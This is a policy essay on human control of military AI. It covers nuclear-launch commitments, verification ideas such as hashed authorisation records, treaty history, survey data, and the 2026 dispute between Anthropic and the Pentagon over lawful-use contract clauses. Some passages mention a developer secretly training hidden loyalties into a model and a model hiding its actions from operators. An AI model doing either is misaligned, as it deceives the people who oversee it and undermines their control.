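Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan have done so, while North Korea and Israel have not. The wording matters because a promise about the launch decision does not necessarily cover the software that warns a leader of an attack.

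| Commitment | What people must control or do | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | All actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions | Non-binding statement |
| United States and China, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Written accounts of a summit |
| US law, December 2024 | Take positive action to carry out the president's decision | Statement of policy |
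| United States and China, November 2026 | Be involved in military decisions made with AI | Spoken account by a US official |

The 2022 statement is the broadest of those on nuclear weapons, because "informing" a decision includes warning and assessment. If Britain let software alone declare that an attack was under way, it would arguably break that promise even if the prime minister then decided to launch. This arrangement would, however, be compatible with what Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima in November 2024.

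Xi and President Trump discussed AI again in November 2026. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Voice of America (2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. China's account of the talks did include a general line about keeping AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

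The "SI" in the headline stands for "super intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?* that an executive order of September 29, 2026, told US agencies to use that term for AI but did not change the legal definition. American promises about "super intelligence" therefore cover ordinary AI as well as systems more capable than people.

Bessent's version covers far more decisions than the Lima statement but sets a weaker requirement, because people can be involved in a decision without controlling it. The promise was also spoken, which makes it easier to deny later, and China has not publicly confirmed it in those words.

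### The Political Declaration and American law

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Endorsing governments commit to having senior officials oversee the most consequential uses of AI, testing systems, training their users and being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding and has no inspectors. The first version included the 2022 promise to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final text of November 2023 left it out.

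In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a presidential order to use nuclear weapons. This policy would rule out an American version of the Soviet Perimeter system that fired without people, but it is weaker than a ban with penalties and leaves room for AI in warning systems.

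The authorisation bill for 2027 could add rules for other weapons. According to Just Security, the House and Senate texts at the end of August 2026 between them included a new command for robotic systems and a requirement that the Pentagon design and use autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. A commander can be responsible for an attack that nobody could have stopped, so responsibility does not guarantee control.

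Lobbying for stricter limits continued into late October, when the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to add safeguards to the bill.

### Whether rules could lower catastrophic risk

A rule can lower catastrophic risk only if it changes what armed forces do in a crisis between major powers. The UN draft's limit on the number of attacks could do this. In the earlier example, two automated forces answer each shot with 1.2 shots on average and fire about 225 shots in the first 100 seconds. If each side's weapons had to stop after 20 shots until a person renewed permission, the two sides could fire at most 40 shots in total without a person deciding to continue.

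A captain facing 30 missiles would not want a defence that stopped after 20 shots, so governments might exempt missile defence or set a much higher limit for it. Captains would be more willing to accept a limit on attack weapons if they believed the other side had one too. As in the security dilemma, that belief depends on having some way to verify the other side's limit.

Checking compliance is difficult because autonomy is software. An update can let a drone that once needed a pilot's approval choose its own targets, and the drone will look the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* notes that AI has no equivalent of the physical measurements that nuclear inspectors rely on. Even if inspectors could read the code, they could not predict everything a neural network will do, and its owner could replace it once they left. States may also refuse to let them look. When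 Turkey accepted the expert group's report, it put on record that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data.

The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in a 2013 working paper that armies record how a person authorised each attack, so that inspectors could check it afterwards. The army would calculate a short code from each record and give the code to an international body at the time, but could keep the record itself secret until an inspection. Changing even one character of the record would change the code, so inspectors could tell whether anyone had altered it.

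If an army faked 1% of its records, inspectors who opened 100 at random would have a 63% chance of picking at least one fake, and a 95% chance if they opened 300. They would still have to recognise it as fake. The code proves that a record has not changed, but the record may have been false to begin with. An army could also leave out some attacks, and a genuine record of someone pressing a button does not show that the person understood the target. Records are therefore more useful for investigating a suspicious attack than for proving that an army never lets its weapons choose targets.

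Limits on physical features are easier to check than limits on software. Governments can count large launchers in satellite images, and a small fuel tank restricts a drone's range whatever its software does. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles took this approach, banning American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, with or without nuclear warheads. Physical limits would work better for large crewless ships and aircraft than for small drones, which Ukraine now makes by the million. Armies can also get around range limits by moving weapons closer to their targets, as Ukraine did when it used trucks to bring short-range drones near Russia's bomber bases. And armies would resist a limit that ignores software, because it would also restrict weapons with human pilots.

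If an autonomous weapon fires by mistake, its owner could use a hotline to explain before the other side retaliates, and neither side would have to reveal its software. In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). A call cannot stop an exchange that lasts seconds, but it might stop the next attack an hour later. A hotline also works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China declined a call between defence chiefs after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A hotline would work better if the owner could support its explanation with a tamper-evident record of the attack.

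### A ban that held and a rule that failed

Some arms agreements last without inspections. In 1995 the parties to the convention under which states now discuss autonomous weapons agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently. Both the United States and China had developed lasers that could do this. The ban has no inspection system, but no army is confirmed to have used such a weapon in war since. Armies lost little by giving up these weapons, because they had other ways to disable enemy soldiers and could still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs.

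The submarine rules of the 1930s failed. They prohibited submarines from sinking a merchant ship before its passengers and crew were safe, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States had accepted them by 1937. On September 3, 1939, the first day of the war between Britain and Germany, a German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* without warning, killing more than 100 people. The submarine's captain said he had mistaken the liner for an armed merchant cruiser. Germany loosened its restrictions on submarine attacks over the following months. In December 1941, the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

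The rules requiring submarines to warn merchant ships before attacking failed because a submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its main protection, and each violation gave the other side a reason to stop complying. Inspectors would not have saved the rules, since everyone could already see that ships were being sunk. A rule that people must approve every drone attack has a similar weakness. If jamming cuts the link between drones and their operators, an army that follows the rule can't attack with its drones, while an enemy that breaks it can keep attacking.

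A promise to keep nuclear launch under human control resembles the ban on blinding lasers, because states with secure nuclear forces give up little by keeping it, even without inspections. For the same reason, the promise changes little about what these states do. It would matter more in a state that feared losing its leaders in a first strike. North Korea may be such a state, and it has not made the promise.

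### Public support in nine countries

Governments may also face pressure from their own people. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. They asked about six military uses of AI, three lethal and three non-lethal. In both the lethal and the non-lethal uses, the AI either advised people, acted with a person in the loop or acted autonomously.

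Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as automation increased. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. This suggests that a rule against it would face less public resistance than limits on other military AI, though it does not show that most people reject such force.

People who saw AI as generally beneficial were much more supportive of its military use. This was the strongest predictor of support among the attitudes studied, followed by favouring military force. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for fully autonomous killing. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may see military AI as dangerous but necessary, which resembles the argument that falling behind is the greater danger.

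The survey took place in January 2026, before the Iran war and the Minab school strike, so opinions may have changed. If the pattern has lasted, public pressure will favour rules on weapons that kill without human approval. It will do less to limit software that recommends targets or warns of nuclear attack, because people accept AI more readily when it only gives advice.

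## How developers who warn of extreme risks are judged for military work

There are no binding international rules for military AI, so a contract between an armed force and an AI company may be the only document that sets out what a model must not do. Some of the companies that sign these contracts also warn that AI could be disastrous. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics ask how people who believe this can supply an army. The Pentagon questions why a supplier should have any say in how the military fights.

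### From bans on military work to lawful-use clauses

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that breaks international norms. OpenAI's rules for users also banned "military and warfare" uses.

OpenAI and Google both later loosened their limits on military work. In January 2024 OpenAI dropped its general ban on military use, though it still told users not to develop weapons with its models. By December it was working with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones. About 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter in May 2024 asking the company to end its military contracts, but in February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Its executives argued that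 democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments with national security.

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms for military users were looser than those for ordinary customers, and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. By July 2025 the Pentagon had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

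Defence secretary Pete Hegseth changed the terms six months later. In the AI strategy he signed on January 9, 2026, he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. Such a lawful-use clause prevents the developer from setting its own limits on how the military uses a model.

xAI accepted the clause for classified work in February. OpenAI announced its own deal on February 27, hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. The terms OpenAI published allow all lawful purposes, but say that its models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. Pentagon policy does not require a person in the loop, so this limit may rule out very little. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon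 Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Under Hegseth's order, Google should have had to accept a similar clause.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on the GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its limits. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

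Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave different reasons for objecting to surveillance of Americans and to fully autonomous weapons. The government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life, so Amodei thinks the law has not caught up with the technology. His main objection to the weapons was that today's models are too unreliable to select and attack targets with no person involved. He also said that the necessary guardrails do not exist yet, and that the Pentagon had not accepted his offer to work with it on making the models more reliable.

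Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military contracts, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without limits. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to label the company a danger to national security while also treating its product as essential.

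Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. The war with Iran began a day later, and Claude was still helping to suggest targets.

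Hegseth signed the formal designations on March 3. On March 4 the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, was still exchanging draft contract language with Amodei and wrote that the two sides were "very close here".

### The government's reasons

Michael had set out the case against Anthropic in a four-page memo dated March 2. He made five main complaints:

- Anthropic insisted on terms that would constrain the Pentagon beyond what the law requires.
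- It wanted an approval role in operational decisions.
- It used the negotiations for publicity and grew hostile in the press.
- Its leaders questioned the use of Claude in a military operation that their existing terms allowed.
- It could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war.

The complaint about an approval role would be the most serious if it were accurate. Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had stated in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander with minutes to stop a missile can't wait for a company's approval. But the call would have loosened a limit that otherwise applied, and the district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage limits.

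The operation was apparently the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic gave the appeals court press reports that said the company had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

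In the San Francisco lawsuit, Anthropic dispelled the fear that it could switch Claude off by showing that it cannot see the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the military has it. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, but still worried that Anthropic might secretly train its own moral and policy judgements into a later version before delivering it. That could happen, and it resembles the secret loyalties that Forethought warns about, but any other supplier could do the same, including one that has signed a lawful-use clause.

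The remaining dispute was over whether the government could trust Anthropic as a supplier. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Lawfare accepted that the government had, from its perspective, real concerns about relying on Anthropic, but argued that the designation had serious legal problems. A military that plans around one model has good reason to worry that the supplier will refuse something new next year. Anthropic's lawyer answered that a customer with such doubts can stop buying.

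### Opposite rulings under two laws

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the government's measures on March 26, but a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington refused on April 8 to pause the designation it was reviewing. MeriTalk reported that the panel weighed a limited financial loss to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. The two courts also reached opposite final rulings.

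| | San Francisco, August 27 | Washington, September 25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | Section 3252, passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
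| Anthropic's right to respond | It should have come before the penalty | The urgency allowed it to come afterwards |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion stands, by two votes to one |

The courts' different views of what counts as a supply chain risk do not contradict each other, because the laws define it differently. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the appeals court's majority opinion, had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the older law. He wrote that the newer law's definition depends on what Anthropic does, not why. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever.

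The rulings conflict on free speech, however. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes Katsas's reasoning that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract even though the company had called for safety limits since its founding. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published his January essay and acted only when he refused the clause.

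Judge Lin noticed that nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. Michael's memo cited Anthropic's conduct in the press as a reason the risk had increased. The government also told her that it would worry about hidden changes to Claude whatever the contract said, so signing the clause might not have protected the company.

In his statement of February 26, Amodei both refused a contract term and criticised the government, so the timing alone can't show which led to the punishment. The memo's complaints about the press are hard to explain if only the contract mattered, but they don't prove that refusing without public comment would have gone unpunished.

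The government's other actions fit poorly with a fear of sabotage. Its lawyers said the designation under the older law would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*. By April, according to news reports that Judge Lin cited, the National Security Agency had begun using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

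Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the Washington ruling. She thought Congress had aimed the 2018 law at subversion and deceit, not at contract limits that a company states openly. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or be officially labelled a threat to national security. Frazier (2026) similarly argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words describe different threats.

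On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials backed the request and warned that the decision threatens all defence contractors (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, 2026). Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the court does not seem to have decided on a rehearing by early December. Until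 it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

### The charge of inconsistency

The courts were deciding what the government may do to a supplier. Whether a company that fears AI should be a supplier at all is a moral question, and the charge against it runs:

1. The developer says that AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. Supplying AI to armed forces adds to that risk.
3. Nobody should knowingly add to the risk of a catastrophe.
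4. The developer should therefore not supply armed forces.

A developer that supplies them anyway is either doing wrong or does not believe its own warnings.

Anthropic accepts the first premise. Amodei rejects the second, at least for most uses, because he believes democracies need AI to defend themselves. His position is therefore consistent, though it may be mistaken. A critic has to show that military use raises the risk.

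The third premise is too strict. A surgeon who operates on a failing heart knowingly adds a risk of death during surgery to avoid a larger one. A more reasonable version would say that nobody should raise the total risk above what it would otherwise be. Defenders of military work can then reply in several ways, and the events of 2026 are relevant to each.

### Some uses are riskier than others

A developer can supply software for travel forms but refuse to connect it to a weapon. The dispute shows that such distinctions can work in practice, at least while the customer agrees to them. While the two limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and praised Claude's performance. Amodei said that, to his knowledge, the limits had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude.

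Anthropic's two limits may not cover the military uses that carry the greatest catastrophic risk. Anthropic did not mention nuclear warning systems in either one, although a false alarm could kill far more people than a faulty drone. Neither limit covers software that finds a rival's submarines or recommends targets for a person to approve. Anthropic also allowed offensive cyber operations, which could accidentally damage a nuclear-armed state's command system.

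Both limits address the danger that a leader could use AI to seize power. Someone planning a coup would want to watch possible opponents and have forces that don't refuse orders. Anthropic's refusal matches its warnings about that danger fairly well, but a critic can reasonably ask why the company had no comparable limit to address nuclear escalation.

### A rival would take the contract

If another company would supply the same thing, refusing changes only whose model the military uses. Suppose a use carries 10 units of risk with a careful developer's model and 12 with a rival's. If the careful developer refuses and the rival is certain to step in, the risk rises from 10 to 12. If the rival steps in only 70% of the time and otherwise the use doesn't happen, the expected risk falls to 8.4 (0.7 × 12). In this example, refusing lowers the expected risk whenever the chance that the rival steps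 in is below 83%.

For most uses in 2026, the chance that another company would take over the work was close to 100%. OpenAI had a deal within hours. By September, the Pentagon planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Other companies also took over Google's work on Project Maven after Google withdrew.

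Hegseth still allowed six months for the transition away from Claude and had considered forcing Anthropic to stay, which suggests that no other model could do the same work immediately. Anthropic chose not to take advantage of that delay and promised to keep Claude available on its proposed terms for as long as the military needed it, to avoid disrupting operations.

The defence that another company would do the work anyway is also weaker when several companies use it at once. If four developers each sign because the other three would, the military gets terms that perhaps none of them would have accepted alone, and that a joint refusal could have changed. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief on Anthropic's side, though both companies went on supplying the Pentagon. Thirty-eight people working in AI told Judge Lin that the government's actions would chill debate about "catastrophic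 misuse".

A company cannot justify every military contract by saying that a rival would otherwise take it. If it accepts a clause allowing any lawful use because a rival would accept the same clause, the military has the same freedom with either supplier. The company then has to show that its model is safer in use, and neither its warnings about extinction nor its reputation for care is evidence of that.

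### Influence from the inside

A company that works with the military may be able to improve how the military uses AI. Anthropic had unusually good opportunities to do this. It supplied models made for classified work, and its chief executive exchanged draft contracts with a senior official for three months and met Hegseth in person.

Before the break, this influence had a real effect, because the two limits were in the Pentagon's terms from the start. But the Pentagon also influenced Anthropic, which agreed in the GenAI.mil talks to give up most of its other restrictions to keep the relationship going. An outsider who saw only the final two limits would not know how much the company had conceded to defend them.

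Anthropic lost the contract when it used its influence to resist a demand, which shows that influence depends on what the customer will tolerate. The loss does not prove that influence is worthless, since Michael's email suggests that a compromise was near and a less public dispute might have ended in one. But other suppliers have now seen that refusing a demand can lose them a contract, and Henderson's warning suggests that they will be less willing to resist.

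OpenAI could answer that by signing it kept working with the Pentagon and can use that position to press for safeguards. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safety measures OpenAI had agreed with the Pentagon "safety theater". He was attacking a competitor that had just benefited from his company's loss, so his judgement is not independent. But the published terms give some support to his complaint about autonomous weapons, because they depend on policy that the Pentagon can change.

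### Deterring war

Amodei's main reason for military work is that AI can help democracies deter and defeat their enemies. A contract dispute can't settle whether a lead in military AI lowers catastrophic risk, because that depends on the wider argument about falling behind.

The dispute shows a tension between this reply and the one from replaceability. American deterrence hardly depends on Anthropic if OpenAI, Google and xAI can do the work equally well. If only Claude is good enough, refusing to supply it would matter a great deal, but so would any harm it did. A developer can say that its model is somewhat better than its rivals', but it then has to accept some of the blame for any harm as well as some of the credit for deterrence.

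The deterrence argument does not support mass surveillance of Americans, one of the disputed uses, because such surveillance would do little to deter China or Russia. This surveillance could help find foreign spies, but Anthropic said it supports lawful counterintelligence. The deterrence argument is stronger for autonomous weapons, which Amodei does not rule out for the future.

### Whether elected governments should decide

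The strongest case for the Pentagon rests on democratic accountability rather than a fear of sabotage. Voters choose the president and Congress, who decide when the country fights and what the armed forces may do. If a company led by an unelected executive such as Dario Amodei can forbid a lawful operation, it has taken over part of a decision that belongs to people whom voters can remove.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the government in court, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto" over lawful operations, because a soldier whose software blocks a lawful order during a battle has no time to find another supplier.

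This argument works well against hidden limits and limits that change during a war, but less well against a limit that both sides have read and signed. The Pentagon can reject the terms and buy elsewhere. Judge Lin agreed that it was free to do so, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it leave. An elected government can decide what its army does even if it can't force every company to take part.

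The objection would be stronger if every capable supplier imposed the same limits, because the Pentagon could no longer buy elsewhere and a few executives would in effect be setting national policy. A joint refusal might make developers' safety demands effective, but it would also make them less democratic.

A lawful-use clause also restricts the government less than it seems to, because it leaves the government to judge the limits of its own power. The executive branch's own lawyers usually decide first what the law allows, often in secret, and the law may not address a new technology. Congress could resolve much of the dispute by restricting the purchase of Americans' data and setting rules for autonomous weapons. Elected representatives would then set the limits, which would bind every supplier.

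### Limits that may be too narrow

People who want much tighter rules make the opposite complaint, that Anthropic's limits are too loose. The surveillance limit protects Americans, but AI-assisted intelligence work may still target everyone else. The weapons limit allows Claude to help choose targets as long as a person approves them. The Iran war showed that this person may have to decide very quickly, and the Minab school strike showed that they may know very little about the target.

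The main reason for the weapons limit, that the systems are not reliable enough, may also stop applying. That objection disappears once test results are good enough, and Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon reach that level of reliability. Greater reliability would not answer the objection that a machine should never decide to kill a person, nor would it remove the danger of a coup.

Amodei has two answers. He based the limit partly on the lack of oversight and guardrails, which better accuracy would not provide. A limit that depends on evidence is also easier to defend to a military customer than a moral rule the customer rejects. The second answer would be more convincing if Anthropic had said what evidence would be enough, such as an error rate, a test against a hostile opponent or a list of required safeguards. Without that, nobody outside the company can predict when it would lift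 the limit.

Two of the appeals judges used the point about unreliability against Anthropic. At the May hearing, Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the replacement models are black boxes too, and if unpredictability is a reason to exclude a supplier, it is at least as good a reason to keep any such model from attacking people on its own.

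### Warnings as marketing

Some sceptics think the warnings are mainly advertising. A company that says its product could endanger civilisation is also telling customers and investors that the product is very powerful. Fear can also lead to regulations that only large companies can afford to follow. Refusing the Pentagon could be another form of advertising, because it makes a firm look principled, and Michael accused Anthropic of using the talks for public relations. Within days of the break, Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store.

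The refusal was also expensive. Anthropic told the court that the full set of penalties could cut its revenue from defence-related customers by 50% to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted it, worried about the designation. Anthropic had reason to give high estimates because it was suing over the losses. But Hegseth had threatened both the designation and a wider ban before Amodei refused, so Anthropic knew that refusing could cost it a great deal of money, and a publicity campaign could have cost much less.

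This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic cares about the two limits. It is weaker evidence that the company believes AI could cause a global catastrophe, because someone could refuse mass surveillance and unreliable weapons without believing that. A warning can be sincere, profitable and correct at once. Judging whether it is correct requires looking at the evidence about AI, because the motives of the person giving the warning don't settle the question.

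### Questions for any developer

The same questions apply to a company that signs a lawful-use clause, one that insists on limits and one that refuses all military work.

"Defence work" ranges from processing travel forms to running a nuclear warning system. A useful description of the work includes which decision will rely on the model, how long people will have to check its output, and what happens if the output is wrong. It also includes the uses the contract leaves open, because a contract that bans only a few uses permits all the others.

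A developer that justifies military work by arguing that another company would do it anyway should name the likely replacement and compare the two companies' models on the task. It should also consider how long the replacement would take. Seven months without a capable model might matter a lot in a war but very little for a system that will enter service in five years. The comparison can favour refusing, for example when the military has no other supplier for a dangerous use, or when several developers are ready to refuse together.

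Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude were purely contractual. The company could not see how the military used the model, so the Pentagon could have broken the limits without Anthropic knowing. The version of Claude made for national security customers records risk scores for users' prompts, but Anthropic has no access to them. An inspector with a security clearance, ideally one who answers to Congress or a court, could examine such records without giving a company power over operations. The contract would also have to define its terms. Without a definition of "mass" surveillance, for example, an inspector could not say whether analysts breached the contract by using a model to search the records of 50,000 Americans.

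**What would make the developer withdraw?** A promise to withdraw if things go wrong means little unless the developer says in advance what would count, such as a proven breach of a limit or a test showing that the model hides its actions from its operators. The developer also has to say what withdrawing would involve. It can refuse to supply the next version of a model, but a copy already on a classified network may keep running, as Claude did during the Iran war. A remote switch would let the developer stop a dangerous use at once, but it would also let a private company disable an army's software in the middle of a battle, which the Pentagon said it feared from Anthropic.
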